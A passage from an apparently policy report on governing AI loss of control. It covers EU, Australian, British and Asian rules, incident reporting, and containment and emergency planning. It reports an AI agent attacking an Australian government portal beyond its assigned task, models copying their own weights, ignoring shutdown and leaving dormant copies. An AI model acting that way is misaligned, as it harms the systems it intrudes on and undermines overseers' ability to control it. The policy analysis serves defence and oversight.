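A third worry is that rules to prevent loss of control would keep American companies ahead. A €10 million outside evaluation takes 1% of annual revenue at a company that brings in €1 billion a year, but only 0.01% at one that brings in €100 billion. A slowdown among the leading companies might also preserve their current ranking. Amodei's assurance that the United States could keep its lead appeals less to the French or Japanese than to Americans.

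How justified this worry is depends on which companies the rules cover. If the rules apply only to the most capable models, a company further behind is exempt and can catch up while the leaders wait. A 90-day pause could let it close up to half of a six-month gap. Rules that covered every developer equally would make catching up harder, so a government with this worry should argue for a threshold or for public money to pay for smaller companies' tests. The worry has no bearing on whether AI can escape control, and it doesn't justify excusing OpenAI or Anthropic from reporting incidents.

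Mistral is one of the companies supporting the Paris declaration, according to Libnanews. Its support suggests that it does not expect such commitments to ruin it, but this evidence is weak because the French announcement set no timetable or penalties. Christoph Neuberger, director of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, told Deutschlandfunk that a balanced legal framework could even become an advantage for Europe. He may be right about customers such as hospitals, which have good reason to pay for a model that someone has checked, but buyers who mainly want the most capable model will care less.

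European leaders would prefer to end their dependence by building competitive models at home. This would give their governments a frontier developer under their own law, which they now lack, and let them inspect its training runs. It would also add another company to the race, with investors and ministers urging it to catch up. Wildberger wants European AI that is "built differently", and if researchers can make such systems easier to control, the extra competitor might reduce the risk. Otherwise, that pressure would give a European developer the same reasons as its rivals to cut its checks short.

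## What the law requires of AI developers

Outside the United States, the European Union has gone furthest in legally requiring developers to address the risk of losing control of AI. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, so it covers American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as well as France's Mistral. South Korea also has a binding law, but its fines are very small. Japan's law relies on companies' cooperation. Australia has announced rules but has not published a bill. Britain's governing party promised binding rules in 2024 but has not proposed any, and Canada's main AI bill lapsed in early 2025.

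### What the EU's AI Act asks of developers

The Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale danger to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and work in five steps:

1. The Act presumes systemic risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.
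2. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.
3. The developer tests the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and then assesses and reduces the systemic risks.
4. It protects the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.
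5. It keeps track of serious incidents and reports them, with possible remedies, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

A developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross the threshold. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold, while training it on 5 trillion tokens would keep it well under. The power to designate smaller models is important because the threshold measures the computation used in training, which is only loosely related to what an agent built on the model can do with a browser and a code terminal.

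A company could meet these broad duties in many ways. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Any other company has to convince the Commission in another way.

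### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Act refers to loss of control only in its recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose. These mention models that copy themselves or train other models. The Code makes loss of control one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Its list of possible sources of the risk includes misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

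Before releasing a new model, a signatory to the Code must work out how people might lose control of it, and test both what it can do and what it tends to do. In most cases the company must also bring in independent evaluators. It must already have defined levels of risk, including at least one that its models have not reached, and explained which levels it considers acceptable. If the new model exceeds the acceptable levels, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must send the AI Office a report on all of this, normally by the day of release. The Code's security rules also treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, so the company must guard against it copying its own weights to an outside computer.

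The main weakness is that each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could look at AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra completed out-of-scope attacks in 29.2% of runs and disagree about whether that risk is acceptable. The AI Office can object, but it needs enough expertise to argue with the people who built the model.

It is also unclear how far the rules cover models that a company has not released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But it also calls on developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which begins with the main training run under the Commission's guidelines. On this reading, a company that intends to sell a model in Europe has duties while it trains the model. The Act may not apply at all to a model that an American company builds only for its own researchers, even though such a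 model could do the most to speed up AI research.

### Deadlines, powers and fines in the EU

The Code turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
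| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. None of these categories is loss of control itself. If an agent ignored a shutdown command for an hour and then stopped without doing any damage, the company might not have to report it, although regulators would learn more from that incident than from many ordinary breaches.

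The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and, if necessary, require access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU. A developer that breaks its duties, deliberately or through negligence, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

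In the year before that date, the Commission issued its guidelines, accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply, and said that it would at first work with signatories that had not yet fully implemented it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. None of these steps forced a company to change or withdraw a model. In September, six weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, von der Leyen asked for frontier development to slow down and proposed inviting the companies to talks.

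In an emergency, a power to withdraw a model from the European market can stop customers in the EU from using it, but it can't stop the developer from training or running it in the United States.

### Australia's review and the bill that does not exist yet

In April 2026 Australia planned to keep relying on existing laws to regulate AI. The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) says that established laws should "remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". The government changed this plan within months because of the Medicare breach.

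On 24 September, the day Albanese disclosed the breach, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ordered a rapid review. The *Terms of Reference* asked reviewers to consider whether Australia's laws, lines of responsibility and information-sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI, what AI companies should report, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter such incidents. The document describes the agent's conduct as "mis-aligned activity", so from the start the government treated the case as a problem with the AI's behaviour as well as a break-in.

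On 10 November, when the government accepted the review's 18 recommendations, it also announced plans for a new law, and reports often run the two together. Bot Mutiny quotes the third recommendation, under which the government should only "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and incidents involving AI agents. The announcement is firmer. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, the law would require frontier AI companies to do six things:

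- keep up security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and Australia's AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that Albanese presented the safeguards as a condition for AI companies to operate in the country.

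The review also calls for the government to examine criminal law. One option, according to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, is a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does something harmful that the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This would avoid a problem with hacking laws, which generally require somebody to have intended the intrusion. In the Medicare case, it seems that nobody did. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

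These are still plans. Piper Alderman notes that the government has published no draft law or start date, and has not defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a notifiable incident. It has not said what "rapidly" means or how large the penalties would be. Infobae reports that in September a junior minister, Andrew Charlton, said the government wanted to introduce bills before the end of the year and pass them early in 2027. By late November, Information Age described dedicated AI safety legislation as something for 2027.

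A parliamentary committee has proposed some of the missing detail, though its recommendations don't change the law either. The committee, made up of government and opposition members, wrote to Albanese on 12 October, recommending that independent experts work inside the leading AI companies and report what they find, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Such access would help where a reporting rule can't, as in the 54 days of the Medicare case when OpenAI did not know what its agent had done.

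Outsiders can't judge whether the planned law fits what went wrong, because the government has kept the review secret. ACS reports that Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the review made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* mentions findings that security at the agency concerned fell short of current best practice. Both could be right, since Marles was also praising the agencies that oversee cybersecurity, and a country with excellent security agencies can still have an old portal that is badly protected.

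### Britain's promise and its cyber bill

Britain's Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of AI before winning the 2024 election. Soon afterwards, the new government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans, that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. It has still not introduced a frontier AI bill.

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, challenged the government on this in a letter to Narayan on 4 September 2026, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack and whether he thought them adequate. She also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient or the government was considering new legal duties. Finally, she questioned how the chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, could keep that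 post after taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Such ties are more worrying in a country that relies on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the British approach. Several directly concern loss of control. The government has no statutory power to obtain access to a model, and companies have no general duty to report AI incidents. The committee also wants enforceable rules on how companies contain models that are still in training or in internal use. The report has sections on a "power to stop" and on stronger safeguards before a developer releases a model irreversibly, such as by publishing its weights.

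The committee's agenda is better suited to dealing with an escaped AI agent than the bill the government is promoting. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks to the authorities within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street. As introduced in November 2025, the bill allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches.

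However, the duty to report falls on the organisation that suffers the attack. An AI developer whose agent attacked a British hospital would have no duty under the bill to tell anyone, unless it also ran one of the services covered. The bill also excludes government departments, even after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The government plans an amendment that would commit it only to reviewing whether to include them.

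### South Korea, Japan and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of very large AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the science ministry. A decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the threshold for the EU's strictest duties, and adds conditions about how advanced and influential the system is.

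The South Korean law's duties are general enough to cover loss of control, though the law does not single out that risk. A company that defies an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine would be negligible for a frontier developer, which might care more about its reputation or its relations with a government whose country makes many of the world's memory chips.

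Japan's AI law, in full effect since September 2025, mainly promotes research and use. It creates a headquarters under the prime minister and calls for companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give guidance, but the law contains no fines. If a developer lost control of a model, the government could use the law to question the developer but not to compel answers.

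Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have placed a binding duty on those responsible for "high-impact" systems to notify a minister as soon as feasible if using a system caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, now points to privacy legislation, but the Medicare case shows that such legislation may not apply to an escaped agent.

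### The 30 days before OpenAI told Australia

OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion on 11 August 2026 and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The table shows what legal obligations to the authorities the company would have had during those 30 days if the same thing had happened to a similar government portal in each of these jurisdictions.

| Jurisdiction | Duty on OpenAI to report | To whom and by when | Penalty for silence |
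|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probable, but open to dispute | AI Office, by 16 August | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Australia, law at the time | No specific duty | None | None |
| Australia, planned law | Very likely | Australian government, "rapidly" | "Significant", amount not set |
| Britain, including the cyber bill | None | None | None |
| South Korea | None with a fixed deadline for a single incident | Science ministry, as part of wider risk management | Up to 30 million won for defying an order |
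| Japan | None | None | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

The European entry is less certain than it looks because the incident does not clearly meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died or fell ill, the portal kept working, and the data were totals rather than personal records. The strongest argument for reporting it comes from the Code, which OpenAI has signed and which counts cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. An agent that ran commands on a government server without permission seems to qualify, though OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the damage was too small or that the model was still in development and not for sale. If the Commission rejected both arguments, it could impose fines, because its power to do so began nine days before OpenAI discovered the incident.

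Under the Code, a report would have reached the EU's AI Office 25 days before OpenAI's email reached Australia, but the Code doesn't require companies to tell the victim. If the incident had happened in a member state, the Commission would probably have alerted the national authorities. But the victim was on another continent, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to warn victims there.

Under Australian law at the time, OpenAI could decide for itself. The police never investigated, so the evidence doesn't support HeadTopics' firm claim that the agent broke no current law. HeadTopics also reports that OpenAI is unlikely to face consequences for the breach, which the prime minister described as minor. The case would surely count as an incident under the planned law, since the government is writing that law in response to it. Whether "rapidly" means two days or ten is undecided.

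Britain's cyber bill would have given a hospital 24 hours to report a serious attack after learning of it. Suppose the portal had belonged to a hospital covered by the bill, and the hospital had learned of the attack when Services Australia first opened OpenAI's email, on the afternoon of 11 September. Its report would have been due a month after OpenAI's own discovery, and the bill would have done nothing to shorten that wait. Canada's lapsed bill probably wouldn't have helped either, because it defined harm as injury, loss or damage to individuals.

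The 30 days were also risky because OpenAI knew about a serious hole in a government server and the people who ran the server did not. Burke said that attackers now exploit a newly discovered flaw in about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years, HeadTopics reports. By that figure, even the EU's five days is slow. A good rule would require a warning to the victim within hours and a fuller account to the regulator within days.

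### Rules that nobody can apply yet

Critics of such laws can fairly complain that the key terms are vague. The Australian government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", but a company with last year's second-best model would struggle to tell from this whether its model counts. Misaligned behaviour is no easier to define. Anthropic's internal monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts, of which staff read about 50. If the law required a report on each flagged transcript, the regulator would also have too many to read.

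The critics are right about the drafting, but better drafting can fix much of the problem. A law could require a report whenever an agent gains access to an outside system without permission, or keeps running after someone has tried to stop it. Lawyers and engineers can both recognise those events. Such a rule would have settled the Medicare case, which a test based on serious harm does not. It would still miss subtler failures, such as a model that slips a flaw into its successor's training data.

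### Relying on companies to report themselves

All the reporting deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. A company that looks carefully for incidents will find more to report than one that doesn't, so the law may put careful companies at a disadvantage.

Fines can give companies a reason to hide break-ins. Suppose a company finds a break-in that outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering. It would pay a €20 million fine if it reported the break-in, and €100 million if it kept quiet and was found out. Keeping quiet would therefore cost €10 million on average, half as much as reporting. If the law cut the fine for an honest report to €2 million, reporting would be cheaper.

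Australia may adopt something like this. The parliamentary committee recommends "limited-use protections", under which regulators could not use information a company was required to disclose as grounds for a penalty, though they could still investigate on their own. The government's announcement doesn't mention these protections, but the government has accepted a recommendation from the rapid review to explore similar ones. Such protections could let a reckless company escape much of the punishment by reporting promptly, if investigators found no evidence independently.

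Evaluators inside the company are a better remedy for a company's failure to look for problems, because they can ask why nobody is monitoring a training run. Whistleblower protection, another gap on the British committee's list, would help for the same reason. Both measures depend on people with the right skills. Prins Ralston, who heads the Australian Computer Society, asked "Where are those people?" in response to the government's plan.

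### Companies beyond a government's reach

National laws are hardest to enforce against companies that develop their models abroad. Australia plans to regulate companies that want to operate there, but the Medicare agent was not part of any product sold there. A developer with no Australian customers could send agents to Australian websites and lose nothing if the regulator banned it from the market. The threat of a criminal charge would probably worry an executive in California only if they planned to travel to Australia.

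The EU has more leverage because it bases its fines on worldwide turnover, requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in Europe, and has a market that few companies would give up. But the Commission can't physically stop a training run in a Californian data centre.

Australia's parliamentary committee suggests that companies training abroad could meet their obligations through the network of AI safety institutes. That would spare them a separate inspection by every country. But access to American companies' models under the Australian law would still depend on American consent. Britain had this problem in 2026, when the US government asked American companies to withhold models from the British institute.

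### The cost to innovation

Strict rules may also drive investment away. HeadTopics argues that threatening to imprison AI executives could discourage companies from building data centres that the Australian government badly wants. It reports that the review itself encourages the leading AI companies to invest locally. A regulator will find it harder to be strict with a company whose investment other ministers are seeking.

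The cost depends on the duty. A report takes a few days of staff time, and OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting. Giving evaluators employee-like access costs far more and lets them see trade secrets. A high threshold protects small companies from both duties. Byrne's committee adds that Britain will get the full benefit of AI only if people trust it, and that the incidents of 2026 have damaged that trust. This argument is plausible for hospitals and schools, but weaker for a developer deciding where to train its next model.

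Another of the Australian committee's proposals has fewer drawbacks. Companies that train new models in Australia would have to give security agencies early access to them. As long as nobody trains frontier models there, the country would lose nothing by this requirement, but its agencies would also get no early access to frontier models.

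## Emergency plans, risk registers and exercises

A law can make a developer report an incident, but the report helps only if somebody in government can act on it. News of the Medicare breach took nine days to get from a public inbox to the Australian prime minister's office. The delay did little harm because the agent had long since finished its task, but an agent that was still active could have spread in that time.

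### What a government would need

Suppose an AI agent is copying itself between rented servers in several countries. A government would need six things to deal with it:

- **Detection**: somebody notices the agent and realises that no person is directing it.
- **A threshold**: officials have agreed in advance what evidence turns a technical fault into an emergency.
- **A named authority**: one person or body decides what to do, including at night.
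- **Powers to contain**: that authority can lawfully order companies to cut off servers or networks.
- **Backup**: hospitals, payments and utilities keep working if containment disrupts them.
- **Contacts**: officials can quickly reach the developer, the cloud companies and other governments.

In their 2025 study for RAND, Somani and colleagues found serious gaps in detection and escalation. Experts disagreed on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control and what the best warning signs were. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few independent checks, and there was no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Somani and colleagues recommended that governments agree on criteria for detection, track computing resources, consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers. They wanted developers to write escalation procedures,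 rehearse them regularly and prepare fast-acting containment measures.

A useful plan would set a separate trigger for each containment measure, because some cost far more than others, and would make the cheap ones available on weak evidence. Suppose an escaped agent would cause £5 billion of damage, and shutting down one cloud company's servers would cost £50 million and prevent half of that damage. The shutdown is worthwhile if officials see at least a 2% chance that the alarm is real. If the only option were to cut off the whole country's internet, at a cost of £2 billion for the same benefit, they would need to be at least 80% sure.

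### Limiting what an AI system can reach

Stix and colleagues concentrate on what people allow an AI system to do before anything goes wrong. They consider the link between a model's abilities and loss of control too poorly understood to plan around, so their playbook covers three things that an organisation can decide for itself:

- **Deployment context**: what the system is for and where it operates.
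- **Affordances**: the tools and resources it can use.
- **Permissions**: what it may do with them.

For example, a health ministry might want an agent to answer questions about spending on medicines. Under the playbook, the ministry would first ask whether this is a high-stakes setting and which other systems could fail along with the agent. It would then consider whether the agent needs the open internet or only a list of approved sites. Finally, it would give the agent the fewest permissions the task requires, such as permission to read a table of totals but not to write files. Stix and colleagues also warn that a highly advanced system might persuade poorly informed staff to grant it more permissions.

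This is sensible advice for any government that uses AI agents, and it costs little. But it would not have protected Australia, because OpenAI decided what its agent could reach during training. Stix and colleagues do not expect such precautions to remove the danger. They think AI systems will probably gain enough access to cause a loss of control once misalignment or a malfunction triggers it. They therefore also want close monitoring and wide-reaching emergency plans that are easy to carry out.

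### Containing a system that has escaped

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with what happens after people have lost control of AI. It considers only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so the Medicare breach would not qualify. It divides the costly cases into adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control for structural reasons, for example because many AI systems react to one another faster than people can intervene.

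For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed in advance, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. For adversarial cases, he recommends escalating step by step, because the AI system may adapt to each measure. Responders would first watch and isolate the system, then cut off networks and computing power, and as a last resort shut down electrical power and production. He accepts that this last step could cause catastrophic harm, and would justify it only to prevent an existential disaster.

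Containment does not end such an incident, because an adversarial system might have left dormant copies on scattered devices that could start up again once the restrictions were lifted. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to eliminate the threat before they restore normal service. Governments would be under great pressure to restore service first, since each hour without a network does visible harm, unlike a dormant copy.

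These approaches differ most on detection. Somani and colleagues at RAND warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone notices. Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework and argues that a response should still work when detection is poor. He has a point about automatic cut-offs, which a sudden surge in activity can trigger before anyone knows the cause. However, a single agent sending a few odd requests to an old statistics portal would not trigger them, so RAND's emphasis on detection seems right for quiet incidents.

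Gruetzemacher's two categories also don't cover the agent in the Medicare case, which pursued an assigned goal by forbidden means. If a far more capable agent did the same and caused a disaster, responders would have to choose between a circuit breaker and escalation without knowing which they needed. He counts gradual dependence on AI as accidental. A circuit breaker could switch off the AI systems in that case, but it would not bring back the staff who knew how to do the work.

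His most practical proposal is to stockpile food, secure medicine supplies and add spare power capacity in advance, so that drastic measures do less harm. A prime minister who knows that hospitals can manage for three days without the internet is more likely to authorise a shutdown in time. These preparations would also help in a flood or a war, which makes them easier to justify to people who doubt that AI will ever escape control.

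### Why a risk register can miss loss of control

Governments usually use a risk register, an official list of emergencies ranked by likelihood and impact, to decide what to prepare for. The ranking stops planners from spending as much on meteorite strikes as on floods, but it requires officials to estimate how likely each emergency is.

Britain's public risk register is based on its National Security Risk Assessment. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an assessed likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Their sources for this date from 2018 and 2021, so the details may have changed.

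Loss of control should meet the likelihood limit. Evan Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or 1,000 times the limit. Even if officials thought his estimate was 100 times too high, the risk would still qualify.

The two-year limit is a bigger obstacle, since many experts think the most serious danger is more than two years away. But the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute now think AI progress could speed up substantially as early as 2027, which is within two years.

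Mengesha and colleagues report that the British register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term trend rather than a discrete event that needs a response. That classification suits problems such as the slow spread of disinformation, but an AI agent's escape would be an event. Planners who have filed AI under long-term trends may never ask who would respond to it.

Even ranking a risk at the top of the register does not guarantee good preparation. Pandemic influenza was the top risk on the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19. A plan for an AI worm that spreads through home computers could likewise be useless against a model running undetected in a commercial data centre.

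### Planning by capability

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments stop asking which AI crisis is most likely and ask instead what they would need to be able to do in many different ones. Defence and homeland security planners already work this way. The method has four steps:

1. **Write the scenarios.** For each type of threat, planners choose three features that can each go one of two ways, and look for a scenario for every combination. For loss of control, the features are whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place.
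2. **List the capabilities.** Each one pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power".
3. **Rate every capability in every scenario.** Raters ask whether it meets a need, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. **Apply a decision rule.** The government decides what it cares about most and sees which capabilities meet that standard in the most scenarios.

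Mengesha and colleagues mention a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Suppose that only one company had the model, and that the model has begun to damage other organisations' systems but has not improved itself. The ratings in this table are illustrative and do not come from Mengesha and colleagues' pilot.

| Capability | Meets a need? | Can be improvised? | Response fails without it? | Effectiveness | Side effects |
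|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order cloud companies to shut down the rented servers | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Bring agencies together under one lead | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Act jointly with the countries where the servers are | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Shut down a region's internet | Yes | No | No | 2 | 3 |
| Withdraw the public version of the model | No | – | – | – | – |

Withdrawing the public version is not an option in this scenario, because there isn't one. Under a "no-regret" rule, a capability must score at least 2 for effectiveness and no more than 2 for side effects. The top three rows pass, but the regional shutdown fails because its side effects are too severe. A stricter rule requiring an effectiveness score of 3 leaves only the order to cloud companies. A government that repeated this for dozens of scenarios would see which capabilities pass repeatedly.

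The exercise becomes difficult when officials have to specify who would act on each row and under what legal power. In Britain, the developer or a cloud company would probably notice the copying first, and neither has a general duty to tell the government. If the servers were in Virginia, a British order might achieve nothing without American help.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 28 scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating themselves and rated each case at most twice, so they put little weight on the results. Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation before a crisis. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis but were much less useful against loss of control.

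Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 worked 90% of the time, independently, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time. A government could have 11 excellent capabilities and still fail if nobody had the authority to use them.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. But under the rule that counted only decisive measures, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed AI system.

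The method does not really avoid the problem of likelihood, because if planners give every scenario equal weight, the choice of scenarios determines the result. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American example in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities towards it. Governments also cannot use the method to decide when to spend money or to measure what they can already do. The method is useful because it replaces an argument about probabilities, which nobody can settle, with specific questions about staff, laws and telephone numbers.

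Two of the recommendations would cost little. One is that governments name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis in advance, and the other is that they check that they have working relationships with developers, suppliers and allied regulators. A Chatham House study that Mengesha and colleagues cite found that in the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and the Covid-19 pandemic, governments built such networks only after the crisis had begun.

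### Britain's plans for incidents involving AI agents

In early 2026 an MP asked the British government what mechanisms coordinated departments' preparedness for losing control of AI. Narayan replied on 5 March, pointing to research but naming no coordinating mechanism.

A second question was about how the institute would receive systematic information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure. Narayan replied on 27 March that the institute shared information with AI developers through close collaboration and passed its insights to departments. He did not explain how a hospital or power company would report an incident to the institute, which was the point of the question. If an AI system at a power company had ignored an operator's command, the institute might never have heard about it.

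By the autumn, the government had begun work on the problem. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan, with the Australian case in mind, said that a breach of Britain's own cyber defences seemed "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* (2026) reports that he promised to develop ways to respond to incidents involving AI agents, in particular to contain them and support the people affected. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute would work on this with the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

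The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), describes loss of control as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", which is more of a definition than Narayan had given in March. The government also acknowledged that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the emergencies the government is designed to handle. It said it would look at how to identify and report near misses, which matter because an agent that almost escaped can reveal the same weakness as one that did.

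Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that any reporting duty might fall only on the victims, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*. She was right about the wording, since the government had mostly promised to explore and consider measures. The Budget did provide some money sixteen days later.

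### What the £500 million covers

Downing Street put the new Budget money for AI security and related defences at £500 million. The main items that Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports come close to that total:

| Item | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Biological threats |
| Cyber defences | £154 million | Cyberattacks |
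| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing and research |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Incidents involving rogue AI agents |

These add up to £479 million. The match may be a coincidence, because Downing Street's summary mentioned testing, cyber defences and public services but not biology. The totals also match only if the £154 million includes two projects that techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists separately: a £70 million centre that finds weaknesses in the country's computer systems and a £60 million defence network called Cyber Shield.

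On any reading, only the £40 million, equal to 8% of £500 million, is specifically for responding to AI agents that act on their own. The £120 million helps with detection but is spread over four years (Martin, 2026, *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*). The new unit is still the closest thing Britain has to a dedicated response team for loss of control. Published accounts of the Budget give the unit's purpose and funding, but not its powers or the department it will belong to. If it cannot give orders to cloud companies, it could investigate an escaped agent but would have to ask others to stop the agent.

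### Who would take charge, and what Britain has rehearsed

Several British ministers and government bodies could lead in an emergency. Narayan is responsible for AI, while the security minister, Dan Jarvis, leads the programme against cyberattacks. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute have the technical staff, and the prime minister chairs the new Cabinet committee. The Cabinet Office led the 2026 National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 of the country's response capabilities and was the first to be challenged by a red team. But Mengesha and colleagues, writing before the Budget, found no one named as responsible for working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require.

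In a report published on 16 November, a House of Lords committee called British emergency planning in general "out of date, underfunded and untested" (The National, *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*, 2026). It found that existing plans mostly dealt with one emergency at a time and did not adequately cover crises that set off others (Raj, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, 2026). The committee wanted a cabinet minister with sole responsibility for resilience and a legal duty on public and private organisations to run regular stress tests.

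The government's next big test is Albiston Shadow, which it calls the largest home defence exercise in recent history. The 2027 exercise will cover hybrid attacks, in which a hostile state combines methods such as hacking and sabotage, according to London Loves Business' *Lords warn 'government appears complacent' over national security*. Officials will practise coordination and keeping services running, which an AI emergency would also require. But a hostile state has leaders who can be threatened or negotiated with. To rehearse loss of control, the organisers would need to add a scenario in which nobody is directing the attack and the developer at first doesn't know that its model is responsible.

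Training has begun on a small scale. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that a course Peter Wallich developed with a colleague at the AI Security Institute has reached more than 400 civil servants. Wallich, who has since left the institute, also said that slow security clearance can keep foreign experts from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. This would be a serious problem in an emergency that lasted only hours.

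### Where cyber plans help and where they do not

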